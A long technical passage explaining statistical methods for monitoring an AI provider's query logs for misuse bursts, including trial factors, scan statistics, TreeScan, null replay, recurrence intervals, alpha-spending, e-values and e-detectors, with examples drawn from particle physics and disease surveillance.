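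In Gross and Vitells's example, a search for a bump of unknown position on a background of known shape, 100 simulations gave an average of 4.34 upcrossings. Multiplying by e^(0.25) to remove the effect of the chosen level gives about 5.6, which they interpret as the effective number of independent regions in the search. They checked the extrapolation against about a million simulated datasets, and it matched the true p-values very well at high levels.

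The trial factor is larger than 5.6, however, and it grows with the local significance Z:

trial factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × (number of regions) × Z

With 5.6 regions, this gives a trial factor of 22 at three sigma, 29 at four and 36 at five. The factor grows with significance because the search not only picks the most favourable region but also shifts the bump slightly within it to fit the fluctuation as well as possible. This shift matters more for tall peaks, which is why ATLAS's trial factor for the Higgs boson depends on the significance level at which it is calculated.

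The number of regions depends on the width of the bump as well as the range. For narrow bumps, Grosso and colleagues estimate that the trial factor is one plus the range divided by the width, multiplied by 0.93 at three sigma, 1.2 at four and 1.5 at five. In a query log, the length of the window corresponds to the width, so a monitor that looks for week-long bursts has fewer independent chances of a false alarm than one that looks for day-long bursts.

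### A year of seven-day windows

The Gross–Vitells recipe doesn't work for a rolling count of flags because it needs a smooth curve. In a search for a bell-shaped bump, each event gains and loses weight gradually as the bump slides past, so the correlation between neighbouring positions starts flat and then curves downwards. Flags enter a seven-day window at full weight and drop out all at once. The correlation between two windows d days apart is therefore 1 − d/7, which falls in a straight line from a kink at its peak, d = 0. Davies's formula uses the curvature of the correlation at that peak, which is infinite at a kink.

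A rolling count is jagged at every scale, so the number of upcrossings depends on how often the monitor checks it. A year of seven-day windows in one series, checked once a day, has 365 windows but only 52 separate weeks, so the effective number of tests must lie between 52 and 365. If the rolling count follows a normal distribution, it crosses the level c₀ = 0.5 about 24 times a year. From that, the Gross–Vitells extrapolation gives about 330 tests at four sigma and just over 400 at five, and the second figure is above the maximum of 365. Grosso and colleagues saw the same problem when they tested too few positions for the curve to look smooth, and their estimate was about twice the true trial factor.

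The mathematics of moving sums handles the kink. If the window slid forward continuously, the effective number of tests at Z sigma would be roughly

(365/7) × Z × (height of the normal curve at Z) / (local p-value at Z)

which is about 880 at four sigma. This is too high because the monitor looks only once a day and misses peaks between looks. *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables* (2019) describes a correction for separate steps that the statistician David Siegmund developed for cumulative sums. For a seven-day window checked daily, Siegmund's correction multiplies the 880 by 0.293, which leaves about 260 effective tests. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2018), in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums*, report that their own corrected formula is very accurate even for short windows.

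The same calculation gives about 200 effective tests at three sigma and 300 at five. The number rises because very high counts depend more on which seven days the window covers, so neighbouring windows behave more like separate tests.

For a daily check, the Bonferroni count of 365 is only about 40% too high at four sigma, and a provider could reasonably accept that. In a series with clumped flags, using the wrong background model can cause an error a hundred times larger. The overlap between windows matters much more when checks are more frequent. If the monitor updated the window every hour, a year would have 8,760 windows but only about 680 effective tests.

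The normal approximation is good enough for counting windows but not for calculating the local p-value. A seven-day window in the example log averages 14 flags with a standard deviation of 3.7, so 29 flags is four standard deviations above the average. The local p-value for 29 flags is one in 32,000 under the normal distribution but one in 3,400 under the Poisson distribution. A window needs at least 32 flags for its Poisson p-value to be as small as one in 32,000.

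### Scan statistics

Monitors rarely know in advance how long a burst will last or how many populations it will involve, so they need a way to compare nine flags in one day with eighteen flags over three days, or with a small rise across ten populations. Epidemiologists have the same problem with outbreaks and usually solve it with the scan statistic that Martin Kulldorff developed for disease clusters.

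Takahashi, Kulldorff and colleagues (2008), in *A flexibly shaped space-time scan statistic for disease outbreak detection and monitoring*, set out the version for daily surveillance. A window is any combination of neighbouring places and recent days that includes today. For each window W, the analyst compares the number of cases inside it, n, with the number expected, μ. If N is the total number of cases in the whole study area and period, the likelihood ratio is

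(n/μ)^n × ((N − n)/(N − μ))^(N − n)

when n is greater than μ, and 1 otherwise. It measures how much better the data fit if the window has its own higher rate than if the rate is normal everywhere. The scan statistic is the largest likelihood ratio over all windows, and the window that produces it is the most likely cluster.

When N is large, the logarithm of the ratio is close to n × ln(n/μ) − (n − μ). In a series that averages two flags a day, a day with nine flags scores 6.5. Three consecutive days with six flags each, for a total of 18 against an expected six, score 7.8. The monitor would therefore rank the sustained rise above the one-day spike, even though each of its three days would score only 2.6 alone and none looks unusual. The local p-values give the same ranking, with one in 18,000 for the three days and one in 4,200 for the spike.

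Since the score is the maximum over thousands of overlapping windows, no simple formula gives its distribution, and the analyst has to compare it with the highest scores from simulated datasets. With B of these, the global p-value is

(1 + number of simulated scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

This accounts for all the overlaps, because the simulated scans use the same windows as the real one. The number of simulations limits how small the p-value can be. Takahashi and colleagues applied the method to clinic records from Massachusetts in August 2005, with 999 simulations a day. They found seven rash cases within six days in one postal area, where 0.04 were expected. The p-value was 0.001, the lowest that 999 simulations can give, however extreme the cluster.

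They also tested a search that allows more shapes. The standard method draws circles around each place, while their flexible version also tries irregular groups of connected places. In simulations of strong outbreaks in New York, the circular method detected an outbreak in a single postal area on its first day 86% of the time, and the flexible one 76%. For a long, thin outbreak beside the Hudson River, the circular method succeeded 60% of the time and the flexible one 66%. Extra shapes raise the score that chance alone can reach, so they help only if real outbreaks often have those shapes.

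Query logs have no map, so a provider has to decide which populations count as neighbours. *Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak detection* (Costa and Kulldorff, 2014) used a network of links instead of circles, joining places that share a border or lie on the same main road. A provider could link accounts that share a payment method or a network address, which is probably closer to how a coordinated campaign spreads than language or country. It would have to choose the links before looking at the burst, because grouping accounts on the basis that they were all flagged last Tuesday uses the same data that the scan is supposed to test.

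The scan statistic also doesn't treat windows of all sizes equally. Almeida, Duarte and colleagues (2011), in *Data-driven inference for the spatial scan statistic*, simulated a million maps without real clusters for each of two regions, one around Belo Horizonte in Brazil and the other in the north-eastern United States. In most of the maps the highest-scoring cluster was very small, so small clusters largely set the threshold for clusters of every size. Among maps whose top cluster was small, only 3% to 4% passed a threshold meant to pass 5%, while among those with a large top cluster, more than 5% did. Almeida and colleagues suggest comparing a cluster found in real data only with simulated clusters of the same size. This matters mostly for borderline results. A provider should choose the comparison beforehand, since picking whichever one gives the smaller p-value would be another way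 of searching.

### Nested categories

The same method works for categories arranged in a tree. Drug safety researchers, who don't know which side effects a new medicine may have, use a tree-based scan statistic called TreeScan. Kulldorff first proposed it in 2003 for disease surveillance, according to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, which reviews 44 studies.

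The most specific diagnoses are the leaves of the tree, and related leaves join into larger branches. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives paralytic ileus (a bowel that stops moving) as an example of a leaf and all diseases of the digestive system as one of the largest branches. A "cut" separates one branch or leaf from the rest of the tree. For each cut G, the analyst counts the events among people who took the drug, c, and the events among people who took any drug, x. If the totals over the whole tree are C and X, the score in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* is

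c × ln(c/x) + (C − c) × ln((C − c)/(X − x))

provided that the drug's share of events is higher inside the cut than outside it. The test statistic is again the highest score over all cuts, and random datasets again supply its distribution. They allow for hundreds or thousands of overlapping cuts without anybody having to work out how much each one overlaps with the others.

For a query log, the leaves could be narrow subjects, such as particular kinds of malware, and the branches broader ones, such as all cyberattacks. The observed count would be today's flags, and the background model would supply the expected share. If three related subjects that each average two flags a day get six on the same day, none is remarkable alone, but their branch has 18 flags against an expected six and scores 7.8, the same as the three-day burst. Searching branches is useful when one campaign spans several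 related subjects, or when the classifier divides similar queries almost at random between neighbouring categories.

A monitor can search the tree and the time windows together. *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* did this for elderly cancer patients, comparing periods within each vaccinated person's record so that fixed differences between people cancelled out. A provider could likewise compare an account's recent flags with its earlier ones, but this works only for accounts with a history, and people planning misuse can avoid the comparison by opening new accounts.

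Very specific leaves get few flags, so most of their daily counts are zero. A Poisson model allows for this, since a Poisson series averaging 0.1 flags a day is empty on 90% of days. But when flags clump, more days are empty than the Poisson distribution predicts. In a negative binomial series with an average of two and a variance of four, 25% of days have no flags, compared with 14% in a Poisson series with the same average. *A tree-based scan statistic for zero-inflated count data* adapts the method to data with excess zeros.

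### Null replay

Scan statistics are one case of a more general method, null replay. The analyst runs the complete monitor on each of many logs that contain no new misuse and records the strongest result from each run. The global p-value is the share of replays with a result at least as strong as the real alarm, calculated with the same (1 + number) / (B + 1) formula. The method works for any search, including one that combines several classifiers, window lengths and ways of grouping users. If the provider tuned the monitor on the logs it scans, each replay has to repeat the tuning.

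Large searches usually work at two levels. Grosso and colleagues describe how MUSiC, a search at the CMS experiment at CERN, looks for deviations in hundreds of types of collision. For each histogram, MUSiC runs about 100,000 simulations to estimate how often chance would produce a deviation anywhere in the histogram as striking as the most striking one observed there. This gives one corrected p-value per histogram. A second round of simulations then estimates how often chance would make the smallest p-value across all histograms as small as the smallest one in the real data.

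For a provider, the first level covers all the windows within one series and the second covers all the series. The monitor might try seven window lengths in each series, from one day to a week, and the first level would reduce the results to a single p-value. This puts series of different sizes and clumpiness on the same scale before the monitor compares them. If the lowest p-value among 1,000 independent series is 0.0001, the second level would give a global p-value of about 10%. If the same users or news stories affect several series, the replays will give a lower global p-value, as long as the replayed logs contain the same connections.

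The main difficulty is preserving the links between series. A simulation that draws each series separately from a negative binomial distribution reproduces the clumps within each series but loses these links. Resampling whole accounts can preserve them, since a user who set off flags in three categories also does so in the simulation. Sudden interest from many users at once has to be added separately, for example by raising the counts in related series on randomly chosen days.

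The analyst can also shuffle the data. The permutation scan that Costa and Kulldorff used randomly shuffles the dates of real cases among their places. Each place and each day keeps its total, so the analyst needs no background model, and a weekly cycle shared by all places can't cause a false alarm. A provider could do the same with the dates and populations of flagged conversations. The method would miss a rise that affects every population equally, and it would give misleading results if one population grew faster than the others. Shuffling single conversations would break up clumps from the same account and make the p-values too small, so the provider should move each account's conversations as a block.

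Real logs from quiet periods avoid these problems because their clumps and connections are genuine, but there are too few of them. With 28 quiet days, for example, the smallest possible p-value for a daily scan is 1/29, or 3.4%. A sensible compromise is to calculate p-values from simulated logs and use the quiet days to check that the simulations produce about the right number of moderately strong results.

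The number of replays depends on how small a p-value the provider needs. To estimate a global p-value of 1% to within about 10%, it needs some 10,000 replays, which should be cheap if the monitor only adds up stored flags. Rarer results take longer, and epidemiologists have a shortcut for them. The highest score in a scan tends to follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for the largest of many random values. The analyst calculates the average and the standard deviation s of the highest scores from the replays, then sets

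θ = 0.78 × s

m = average − 0.58 × θ

global p-value = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − m)/θ))

where x is the score of the real alarm. Almeida and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 simulations with a fitted Gumbel curve were as accurate as 10,000 without one. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* recommends at least 999 when possible, and sees little benefit from the shortcut at ordinary levels such as 5% or 1%.

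Low counts make the shortcut less reliable. In a one-day scan of the example log, a fitted Gumbel curve gives global p-values of 0.11 for nine flags and 0.0001 for thirteen, both about half the correct values. The error arises mostly because the curve is smooth, while the scores jump with each additional flag. Using the midpoint between the scores for twelve and thirteen flags, instead of the score for thirteen, removes most of the error.

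Often the analyst doesn't need replays. Algeri, van Dyk and colleagues (2016), in *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect*, point out that the global p-value can't be lower than the local one or higher than the Bonferroni limit. They therefore suggest starting with the tests that need the least computation. If the local p-value misses the required level, the global one does too, and if the Bonferroni value passes, no finer correction is necessary. They tried this on 100,000 simulated datasets without a signal, with the more computationally demanding Gross–Vitells method as the last step, and the local p-value alone settled 97% of them. In another simulation, with 80 overlapping tests, Bonferroni gave 5.15 sigma and Gross–Vitells 5.19, so the extra computation would not have changed the conclusion.

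Suppose the provider with the example log wants a global p-value below 1% for a one-day scan. It can use the local p-value to dismiss counts of six or fewer flags, and the Bonferroni correction to accept counts of eleven or more. It needs a replay only for counts from seven to ten.

### How far "elsewhere" extends

All these methods need a definition of the search space, meaning every window, population, category and monitor setting in which an excess would have been reported. Grosso and colleagues distinguish three scopes, from a single distribution, such as one mass histogram, to a group of related analyses, to everything a laboratory does. They compare these to the views of a graduate student, the head of a search programme and the director of the laboratory, who could reasonably disagree about how surprising the same three-sigma bump is.

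Nine flags in the example log look just as different from different positions in a company:

| Scope of the search | Series | Chance of nine or more flags somewhere in one day |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst watching one category | 25 | 0.6% |
| One team watching the whole example log | 1,000 | 21% |
| A provider with ten such teams | 10,000 | 91% |

Physicists normally report the global p-value for the analyst's own search and rely on the five-sigma threshold, which is strict enough to account for wider scopes. Grosso and colleagues accept this convention but insist that the analyst state which definition of "elsewhere" the p-value uses. Nobody formally corrects for all the searches at a laboratory. If they did, starting a new search for one particle would weaken the evidence for a different one.

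A provider can't rely on such a margin, because a five-sigma threshold would miss modest campaigns. Matching the scope to the people who act on the alarms makes more sense. If one group of investigators handles the alarms from all ten teams, it will see nine-flag bursts by chance on most days, and a p-value that covers only one team's log will mislead it. If each team investigates its own alarms, the team's 1,000 series are the right scope.

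The search space also includes places where the analyst looked and found nothing. Cowan (2013), in *Statistics for Searches at the LHC*, points out that physicists searching for a peak may have looked at other variables besides mass, including some where they found no peak. A provider faces the same question when an analyst scrolls through forty charts of flags and writes a report about one. The report may describe a search of 25 series, but the analyst would have written about a burst in any of the forty categories, so the correct number is 25 × 40, or 1,000. Series that nobody would have reported don't add to the trial factor. For example, a provider may record flags for mild profanity but would never investigate a rise in them.

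A provider should count categories that investigators have recently checked and cleared if it would still react to a new burst in one of them. Grosso and colleagues discuss a similar case from the Higgs search, where an earlier experiment had already excluded low masses at 95% confidence. They favour keeping those masses in the search space, because physicists would still have claimed a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there.

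Cowan argues that the boundary is too arbitrary to justify much work on an exact correction, and recommends reporting the local p-value with an approximate correction. The Higgs result supports this. ATLAS's local significance of 5.9 sigma falls to 5.1 when corrected for a search range of 110 to 600 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics), and to 5.3 for a range of 110 to 150 GeV. The wider range is twelve times as long, but its global p-value is only about three times as high. Weaker results are more sensitive to the choice of boundary, as the nine flags show. For weaker results, the provider needs a list of everything the monitor searches, written before the scan, and a record of any extra charts that analysts open afterwards.

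Information from outside the log can make the search space much smaller. If another company warns the provider on Monday that a group of free accounts writing in Spanish is about to ask for help with malware, and the matching series gets nine flags on Tuesday, the trial factor is one. A burst that would be routine in a scan of 1,000 series is then a one in 4,200 event. The warning has to come first, because anyone who has seen the burst can think of a reason to have expected it.

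## Allowing for repeated looks as the log grows

A global p-value covers one scan, but a provider scans its log every day for as long as it offers the model. Suppose each day's scan of one query category, covering all its populations and windows, has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 31% over a year and 97% over ten years, and it approaches 100% as the scans continue. The provider therefore has to decide how often it can tolerate a false alarm.

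Physicists have a milder version of this problem, which Grosso and colleagues call "look-elsewhen". They add new collisions to the old ones and test the whole dataset again, so each test mostly repeats the last. The highest significance they can expect by chance grows only as √(2 ln ln n), where n is the amount of data, which gives about 2.0 sigma for n = 1,000 and 2.3 for a million. A daily scan of a query log tests mostly new data, so its highest chance result grows faster. The strongest of 1,000 independent results is typically around 3.1 sigma, and the strongest of a million around 4.8.

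### Recurrence interval and average run length

An alarm's recurrence interval is the time in which chance alone would produce, on average, one alarm at least as strong. For a daily scan it is 1/p days, where p is that day's global p-value. A monitor's average run length is the average time from switching it on to its first false alarm, if nothing ever changes. If the days are independent and the monitor raises an alarm at p-values of 0.001 or less, its average run length is 1,000 days, which is also the recurrence interval of an alarm with a p-value of exactly 0.001.

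Running more scans makes false alarms more frequent. If the provider scans each of the example log's 40 categories separately, and each scan is independent and uses the 0.001 threshold, the team can expect a false alarm every 25 days. An analyst who sees a recurrence interval of 1,000 days on one of these alarms could easily think false alarms come once in three years, when the team gets one almost every month. The interval on an alarm should therefore account for every scan whose alarms go to the same investigators.

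The two measures differ when the scans on neighbouring days share data. A seven-day window in a single series exceeds three sigma on about one day in 740, which gives a recurrence interval of 740 days. But a window that is unusually high today is often still high tomorrow, so alarms tend to fall on consecutive days. At three sigma, a year of these windows is equivalent to only about 200 independent tests, which makes the average run length about 1,350 days.

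### The dispute over prospective scans

Woodall, Marshall and colleagues (2008), in *On the use and evaluation of prospective scan methods for health‐related surveillance*, showed that the recurrence interval leaves out important aspects of a monitor's performance. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Evaluation of Scan Methods Used in the Monitoring of Public Health Surveillance* (2007), shows that the supposed link between the recurrence interval and the average time to an alarm does not hold when daily results are correlated. It proposes also reporting the average time between runs of alarms and the average length of a run. These measures would distinguish two monitors that both raise false alarms on one day in 1,000, one on single days about three years apart and the other in ten-day runs 27 years apart.

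Neither the recurrence interval nor the average run length measures how quickly a monitor detects a real increase. The thesis compares a scan over time with a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of the evidence for an increase and resets it whenever it falls too low. The CUSUM chart typically detected increases faster.

Correa, Assunção and Costa (2014), in *A critical look at prospective surveillance using a scan statistic*, concluded that the usual signal rules in SaTScan, the free software that most health departments use for scan statistics, don't adjust properly for repeated tests. In their analysis, the chosen significance level was unrelated to the recurrence interval or the average run length, and the average run length could be infinite. They "strongly oppose" using the scan statistic with these rules for continuing surveillance.

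A monitor can have an infinite average run length because it becomes less sensitive over time. Suppose a provider corrects each day's p-value for the number of scans it has run so far, and raises an alarm when the corrected value is below 5%. The uncorrected p-value must then be below 0.05 on the first day, but below about 0.00005 after 1,000 days, so a real campaign has to be stronger every year to set off an alarm. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over those 1,000 days is 32%, well above the 5% threshold. That chance keeps rising towards 100%, but so slowly that the average wait for a false alarm is infinite.

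Kulldorff, who developed the scan statistic, and Ken Kleinman published a reply in 2015, and health departments still use recurrence intervals. The basic definition is still valid despite the criticism. The expected number of alarms over a period is the sum of the expected numbers for each day, however the days are related. So if each day's p-value is correct, alarms with a recurrence interval of at least 1,000 days will occur on average on one day in 1,000. Woodall and colleagues are also right that this average doesn't measure runs of alarms or the speed of detection. A provider can measure both by running the monitor on quiet logs, and then on the same logs with invented campaigns added.

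Users of the method agree that a 5% threshold is too lenient for repeated scans. Levin-Rector (2024), in *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan*, a guide based on New York City's system, calculates that a daily scan with this threshold would raise about 18 false signals a year for each disease. *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires' disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015* applied the same threshold in simulated surveillance of ten American states. The scans produced 39 separate signals, and none matched a cluster that health departments had found by traditional methods. In six of the eight states that had signals, the median recurrence interval was less than 100 days.

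### New York's daily scans

New York's health department has run SaTScan every day since 2014. Its standard analysis alerts staff to clusters with a recurrence interval of at least 100 days. Levin-Rector calls a cluster weak if its recurrence interval is below one year, moderate from one year to five, strong from five to 100, and very strong beyond that. *Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan* uses the same 100-day threshold because the analysts would rather get a few weak signals than miss an outbreak.

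On this scale, nine flags in the example log wouldn't count as a signal, because a daily scan of all 1,000 series reaches nine by chance about every five days. Eleven flags are a weak signal, with a recurrence interval of 120 days. Twelve are moderate, at two years, and thirteen are strong, at 13 years. These intervals are based on the Poisson background model, and all of them would be much shorter if flags were clumped.

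The 100 days apply to each disease separately, and the city monitors more than 70. If it scanned 70 at this threshold, chance could produce up to 255 signals a year, although rare diseases produce fewer than the formula predicts. A health department can probably handle that many, because a first check often means checking a patient list for duplicates and shared addresses. A provider may find it harder to justify opening private conversations that often in response to chance signals.

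*Detecting COVID-19 Clusters at High Spatiotemporal Resolution* (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the daily scans for COVID-19 that the city started in June 2020. The city searched 2,165 census tracts for places where the share of positive tests was rising, or falling more slowly than in the rest of the city. The scans covered clusters lasting up to seven days, and from mid-July a second scan covered clusters of up to 21 days.

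By the end of July, two clusters had led to public health action, and neither would have passed the 100-day threshold. On June 22, the only cluster on the list was six patients living in an area with a radius of 0.6 kilometres. Its recurrence interval was one day, so chance alone would be expected to produce a cluster like it every day. But cases were falling across the city, and staff decided to interview the patients. They learned that two had attended the same gathering, where people had not kept their distance, and the city began testing and contact tracing. The other cluster, detected on July 15, had 20 cases and a recurrence interval of 55 days. It helped the city choose an area for extra testing.

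Staff also tried to investigate about 65 other clusters and found no further links between patients. That isn't surprising if they were following up clusters with intervals as short as one day, because about 50 of those would be expected by chance in the seven weeks the system had been running. Greene and colleagues suggest other reasons, including patients who didn't respond and infections that spread through many small gatherings. The city later stopped interviewing patients just because they belonged to a cluster, and instead used the clusters to decide where to send resources.

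The gathering shows that a weak signal can be worth following up when checking it takes little effort. It's much less clear that the success was due to the scan, since it succeeded once in more than 60 attempts.

### Spending a fixed error budget

Some providers may want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example if every alarm automatically suspends accounts. Researchers running clinical trials have the same need. They want to check the results partway through and stop early if a drug clearly works, but each look increases the chance of a false positive. Group sequential methods fix a small number of looks in advance, with a stricter threshold at each. Alpha-spending is more flexible. As Grosso and colleagues explain, it divides the permitted error probability over time, so researchers don't have to schedule the looks in advance.

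A provider that monitors a log indefinitely and accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm could allot half of that chance to the first year, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, so that some always remains for later years. The first year then gets 2.5%, or about 0.007% a day. In the example log, the threshold would be 14 flags in one series in the first year and 17 in the tenth. If the flags are clumped, with a variance of four, the threshold rises from 28 to 38 over the same period.

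When alpha-spending has no end date, a campaign that would have caused an alarm in the first year can go unnoticed in the tenth because the monitor has been running longer. Correa and colleagues found the same drawback in the scan statistic, although here the provider has chosen it. Alpha-spending makes more sense for a review with an end date, such as one covering the first three months after a model's release. The provider can then check the log as often as it likes and still know the total chance of a false alarm.

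### E-values

Another method needs neither a schedule nor an error budget. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most one when there is no anomaly. The simplest example is a likelihood ratio. If a provider expects a campaign to raise a series from two flags a day to six, the e-value of a day with k flags is the Poisson probability of k with an average of six, divided by the probability with an average of two:

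e-value = e^(−4) × 3^k

A day with two flags has an e-value of 0.16, and a day with nine has one of about 360. The e-value is like the payout on a fair one-dollar bet that the series is busier than usual. A gambler who makes this bet every morning gets back 16 cents or less on most ordinary days and about $360 on a day with nine flags. If nothing unusual is going on, the gambler breaks even on average.

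An e-value that averages at most one reaches 360 at most one time in 360. The local p-value for nine flags is one in 4,200, so for a single test, the e-value makes the evidence look about twelve times weaker than it is. But e-values are easy to combine, because the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even when the same users or news stories affect all of them. In the average over the 1,000 series in the example log, the nine flags contribute only 0.36, which is no evidence.

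The series don't have to be weighted equally in the average. If the provider had given that series 10% of the weight in advance, perhaps because a new way around the model's safeguards was circulating among its users, the nine flags would contribute 36. Chance can produce a total that high at most 2.8% of the time. The other 999 series share the remaining 90%, so each loses only a tenth of the evidence it would have under equal weights. Unequal weights let the provider use a vague tip without treating it as an exact prediction with a trial factor of one. The provider must still set the weights before it sees the day's counts, as it would for an exact prediction.

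An analyst can combine evidence from successive days by multiplying the e-values. Three days with six flags each have e-values of about 13 apiece, and their product is 2,380, well above the 360 for a single day with nine flags. This running product is an e-process if, when there is no anomaly, each day's e-value averages at most one given everything that happened before. An e-process is a running score whose average under no anomaly is at most one, whenever the analyst decides to stop. By Ville's inequality, if there is no anomaly, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100, no matter how long the game lasts or how often the gambler counts the money.

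The guarantee depends on the background model just as much as a p-value does. If a series has grown from two flags a day to 3.4, each day's "e-value" averages 16 instead of one. If flags still average two a day but clump so that the variance is four, the average "e-value" is infinite, because 3^k grows faster than the probability of k flags shrinks. The provider can fix this by using negative binomial probabilities in both halves of the ratio. With the variance set to twice the average in both, nine flags have an e-value of about 12.5 instead of 360.

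### When a campaign could start on any day

An e-process tests whether a series has been unusual since a fixed starting date. A typical quiet day multiplies its score by 0.16, so after 30 quiet days the score has fallen to around 10^(−24). If a campaign then triples the flags, the score grows about thirteenfold a day and takes three weeks just to return to its starting value of one.

The solution in Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, is to start a new e-process every day and add up all their scores. The result is an e-detector. When the scores are running products, the analyst doesn't need to store them separately, because today's total M follows from yesterday's:

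M today = (today's e-value) × (M yesterday + 1)

The "+ 1" is the dollar that each day's new process starts with. Without misuse, each process is worth at most one dollar on average, so the average total can't exceed the number of days since monitoring began. A monitor that raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000 will therefore run for at least 1,000 days on average before its first false alarm. Shin and colleagues prove that any alarm threshold 1/α guarantees an average of at least 1/α days before the first false alarm, even if the daily counts depend on each other and follow different distributions.

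A CUSUM version keeps only the highest score instead of the sum. CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay when the distributions before and after the change are known exactly and the threshold is set for them, but a provider rarely has that knowledge. With the general threshold of 1/α, the sum never raises an alarm later than the maximum. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum for data whose normal behaviour shifts over time.

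After a run of ordinary days in the example log, M settles at about 0.2. Nine flags raise it to around 430, and a return to two flags a day brings it back down. With six flags a day, M goes from 16 on the first day to 227 on the second and 3,042 on the third. That is enough for an alarm if the provider watches only this series. To watch all of them, it can take a weighted average of the 1,000 e-detectors, which is itself an e-detector. For an average run length of at least 1,000 days across the whole log, the wait depends on the weight the series received in advance:

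| Weight of the series | Score it needs | Days with six flags until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no other series watched) | 1,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4 |
| 0.1% (equal weights) | 1,000,000 | 6 |

Looking at 1,000 series instead of one only doubles the delay, because the evidence multiplies from day to day. But with equal weights, a one-day burst has to reach 17 flags to raise an alarm, while a daily scan with Poisson p-values would need only 13 for the same average run length. E-detectors are therefore better suited to finding campaigns that last several days. A provider that also cares about one-day bursts should run an ordinary scan alongside them and count the false alarms from both.

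The provider doesn't have to know in advance how large the rise will be. It can average e-detectors designed for a doubling, a tripling and a tenfold increase, which slightly slows the detection of each. It also doesn't have to assume a Poisson distribution. Shin and colleagues tested their method on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, over eight seasons. They assumed only that the margin never exceeded 80 points and that the team had been losing by at least one point on average. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. A monitor could make similarly weak assumptions about the share of active accounts that set off a flag each day, which always lies between zero and one. It would still need a reliable upper limit for the normal average of that share.

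Shin and colleagues also show how to limit the total chance of a false alarm by giving each new process a smaller stake, so that the stakes total at most one dollar. As with alpha-spending, detection then slows as the monitor ages, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the monitor's age.

### Online control of the false discovery rate

A provider that finds real misuse every week may care less about the number of false alarms than about their share of all alarms. The expected share is the false discovery rate, and online methods try to limit it while new tests keep arriving. In a simple rule called LOND, the p-value that test number t has to reach is

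α × β_t × (1 + number of alarms so far)

where α is the permitted false discovery rate and the fractions β_t are fixed in advance and add up to one. If the monitor never raises an alarm, this is plain alpha-spending. Every alarm loosens the later thresholds, on the reasoning that one false alarm among ten matters less than one on its own. With α at 10%, β_t equal to 1/(t(t + 1)) and one scan of the example log a day, the scan on day 100 needs 15 flags if there have been no alarms and 14 if there have been nine.

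That's a modest gain, and the rule has a weakness in query logs. It counts an alarm as a success whenever the background model is wrong, whether the cause is misuse or a benign surge. If the provider scans each category separately and a classifier update sets off alarms in 20 of them, the later thresholds become up to 21 times as loose, even though nobody has found any misuse. The provider could count only alarms that investigators have confirmed, but confirmation may take weeks, and the standard guarantee doesn't cover this variation. The guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent, and tests on overlapping windows aren't.

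A low false discovery rate also conflicts with a finite average run length. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) points out that a monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if no series ever changes. In that case, all the changes reported at the time of the alarm are false. The paper instead proposes a class of "error over patience" measures, which weigh errors against the time spent monitoring. This supports having a provider report false alarms per month and separately record the share of all alarms that investigators confirm.

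### Tests on AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI systems, mostly to catch mistakes or falling quality rather than misuse. In *E-valuator* (2025), Sadhuka and colleagues monitor AI agents while they work. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises the design, a second model scores after each step how likely the agent is to reach a correct result. The monitor then divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in a failed run by the probability of seeing them in a successful run. In a run that is going to succeed, this ratio is an e-process, so a monitor that intervenes when the ratio reaches 20 will interrupt at most 5% of such runs, however many steps they take.

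A provider could treat an account's successive conversations like the steps of a run, and compare the scores of accounts banned for misuse with those of ordinary accounts. A poor estimate of the score probabilities for misuse makes the monitor slower but can't cause extra false alarms, because any probability distribution in the numerator of the ratio gives a valid e-process. The false-alarm guarantee does depend on a good estimate for ordinary accounts. This suits providers, since they have few confirmed cases of misuse and a great deal of ordinary traffic.

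*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes a monitor for systems that retrieve documents to help answer questions. It raises an alarm if the rate of misses has risen above an allowed level. In one test, the monitor was run on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, as it answered questions from an exam benchmark. After 500 queries, all the questions switched to one of 14 subjects. With false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 queries for every switch that a separate audit had rated harmful, and for none that the audit had rated acceptable. The result was this clean partly because the repeated runs drew on the same pool of questions. With new questions each time, the detection rate rose gradually with the size of the problem. The false-alarm guarantee held in simulations, where the rate was at most 4%. But a complete change of subject is a far larger shift than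 a misuse campaign, which might add seven flags to a log that already gets 2,000 a day.

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates a customer service assistant that invents facts in 28% of conversations, with an alarm if the rate rises above 30%. Each week, an AI model judges 100 conversations and people check 20 of them. Over 50 weeks with no change in the rate, calculating a fresh confidence interval each week led to four false alarms, while the library's monitor, which allows for repeated looks, raised none.

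In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The weekly intervals gave their first alarm in week 10, before anything had changed. The library's monitor raised no alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55%, even with a lenient setting that allowed up to a 30% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Much of the delay came from averaging over every week since launch. By week 50 the running average had reached only 44%, although the true rate was 63%. An e-detector would have a shorter delay here, because the processes it starts after the change don't include the earlier good weeks.

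## Setting the trial factor when the monitor was tuned on the same logs

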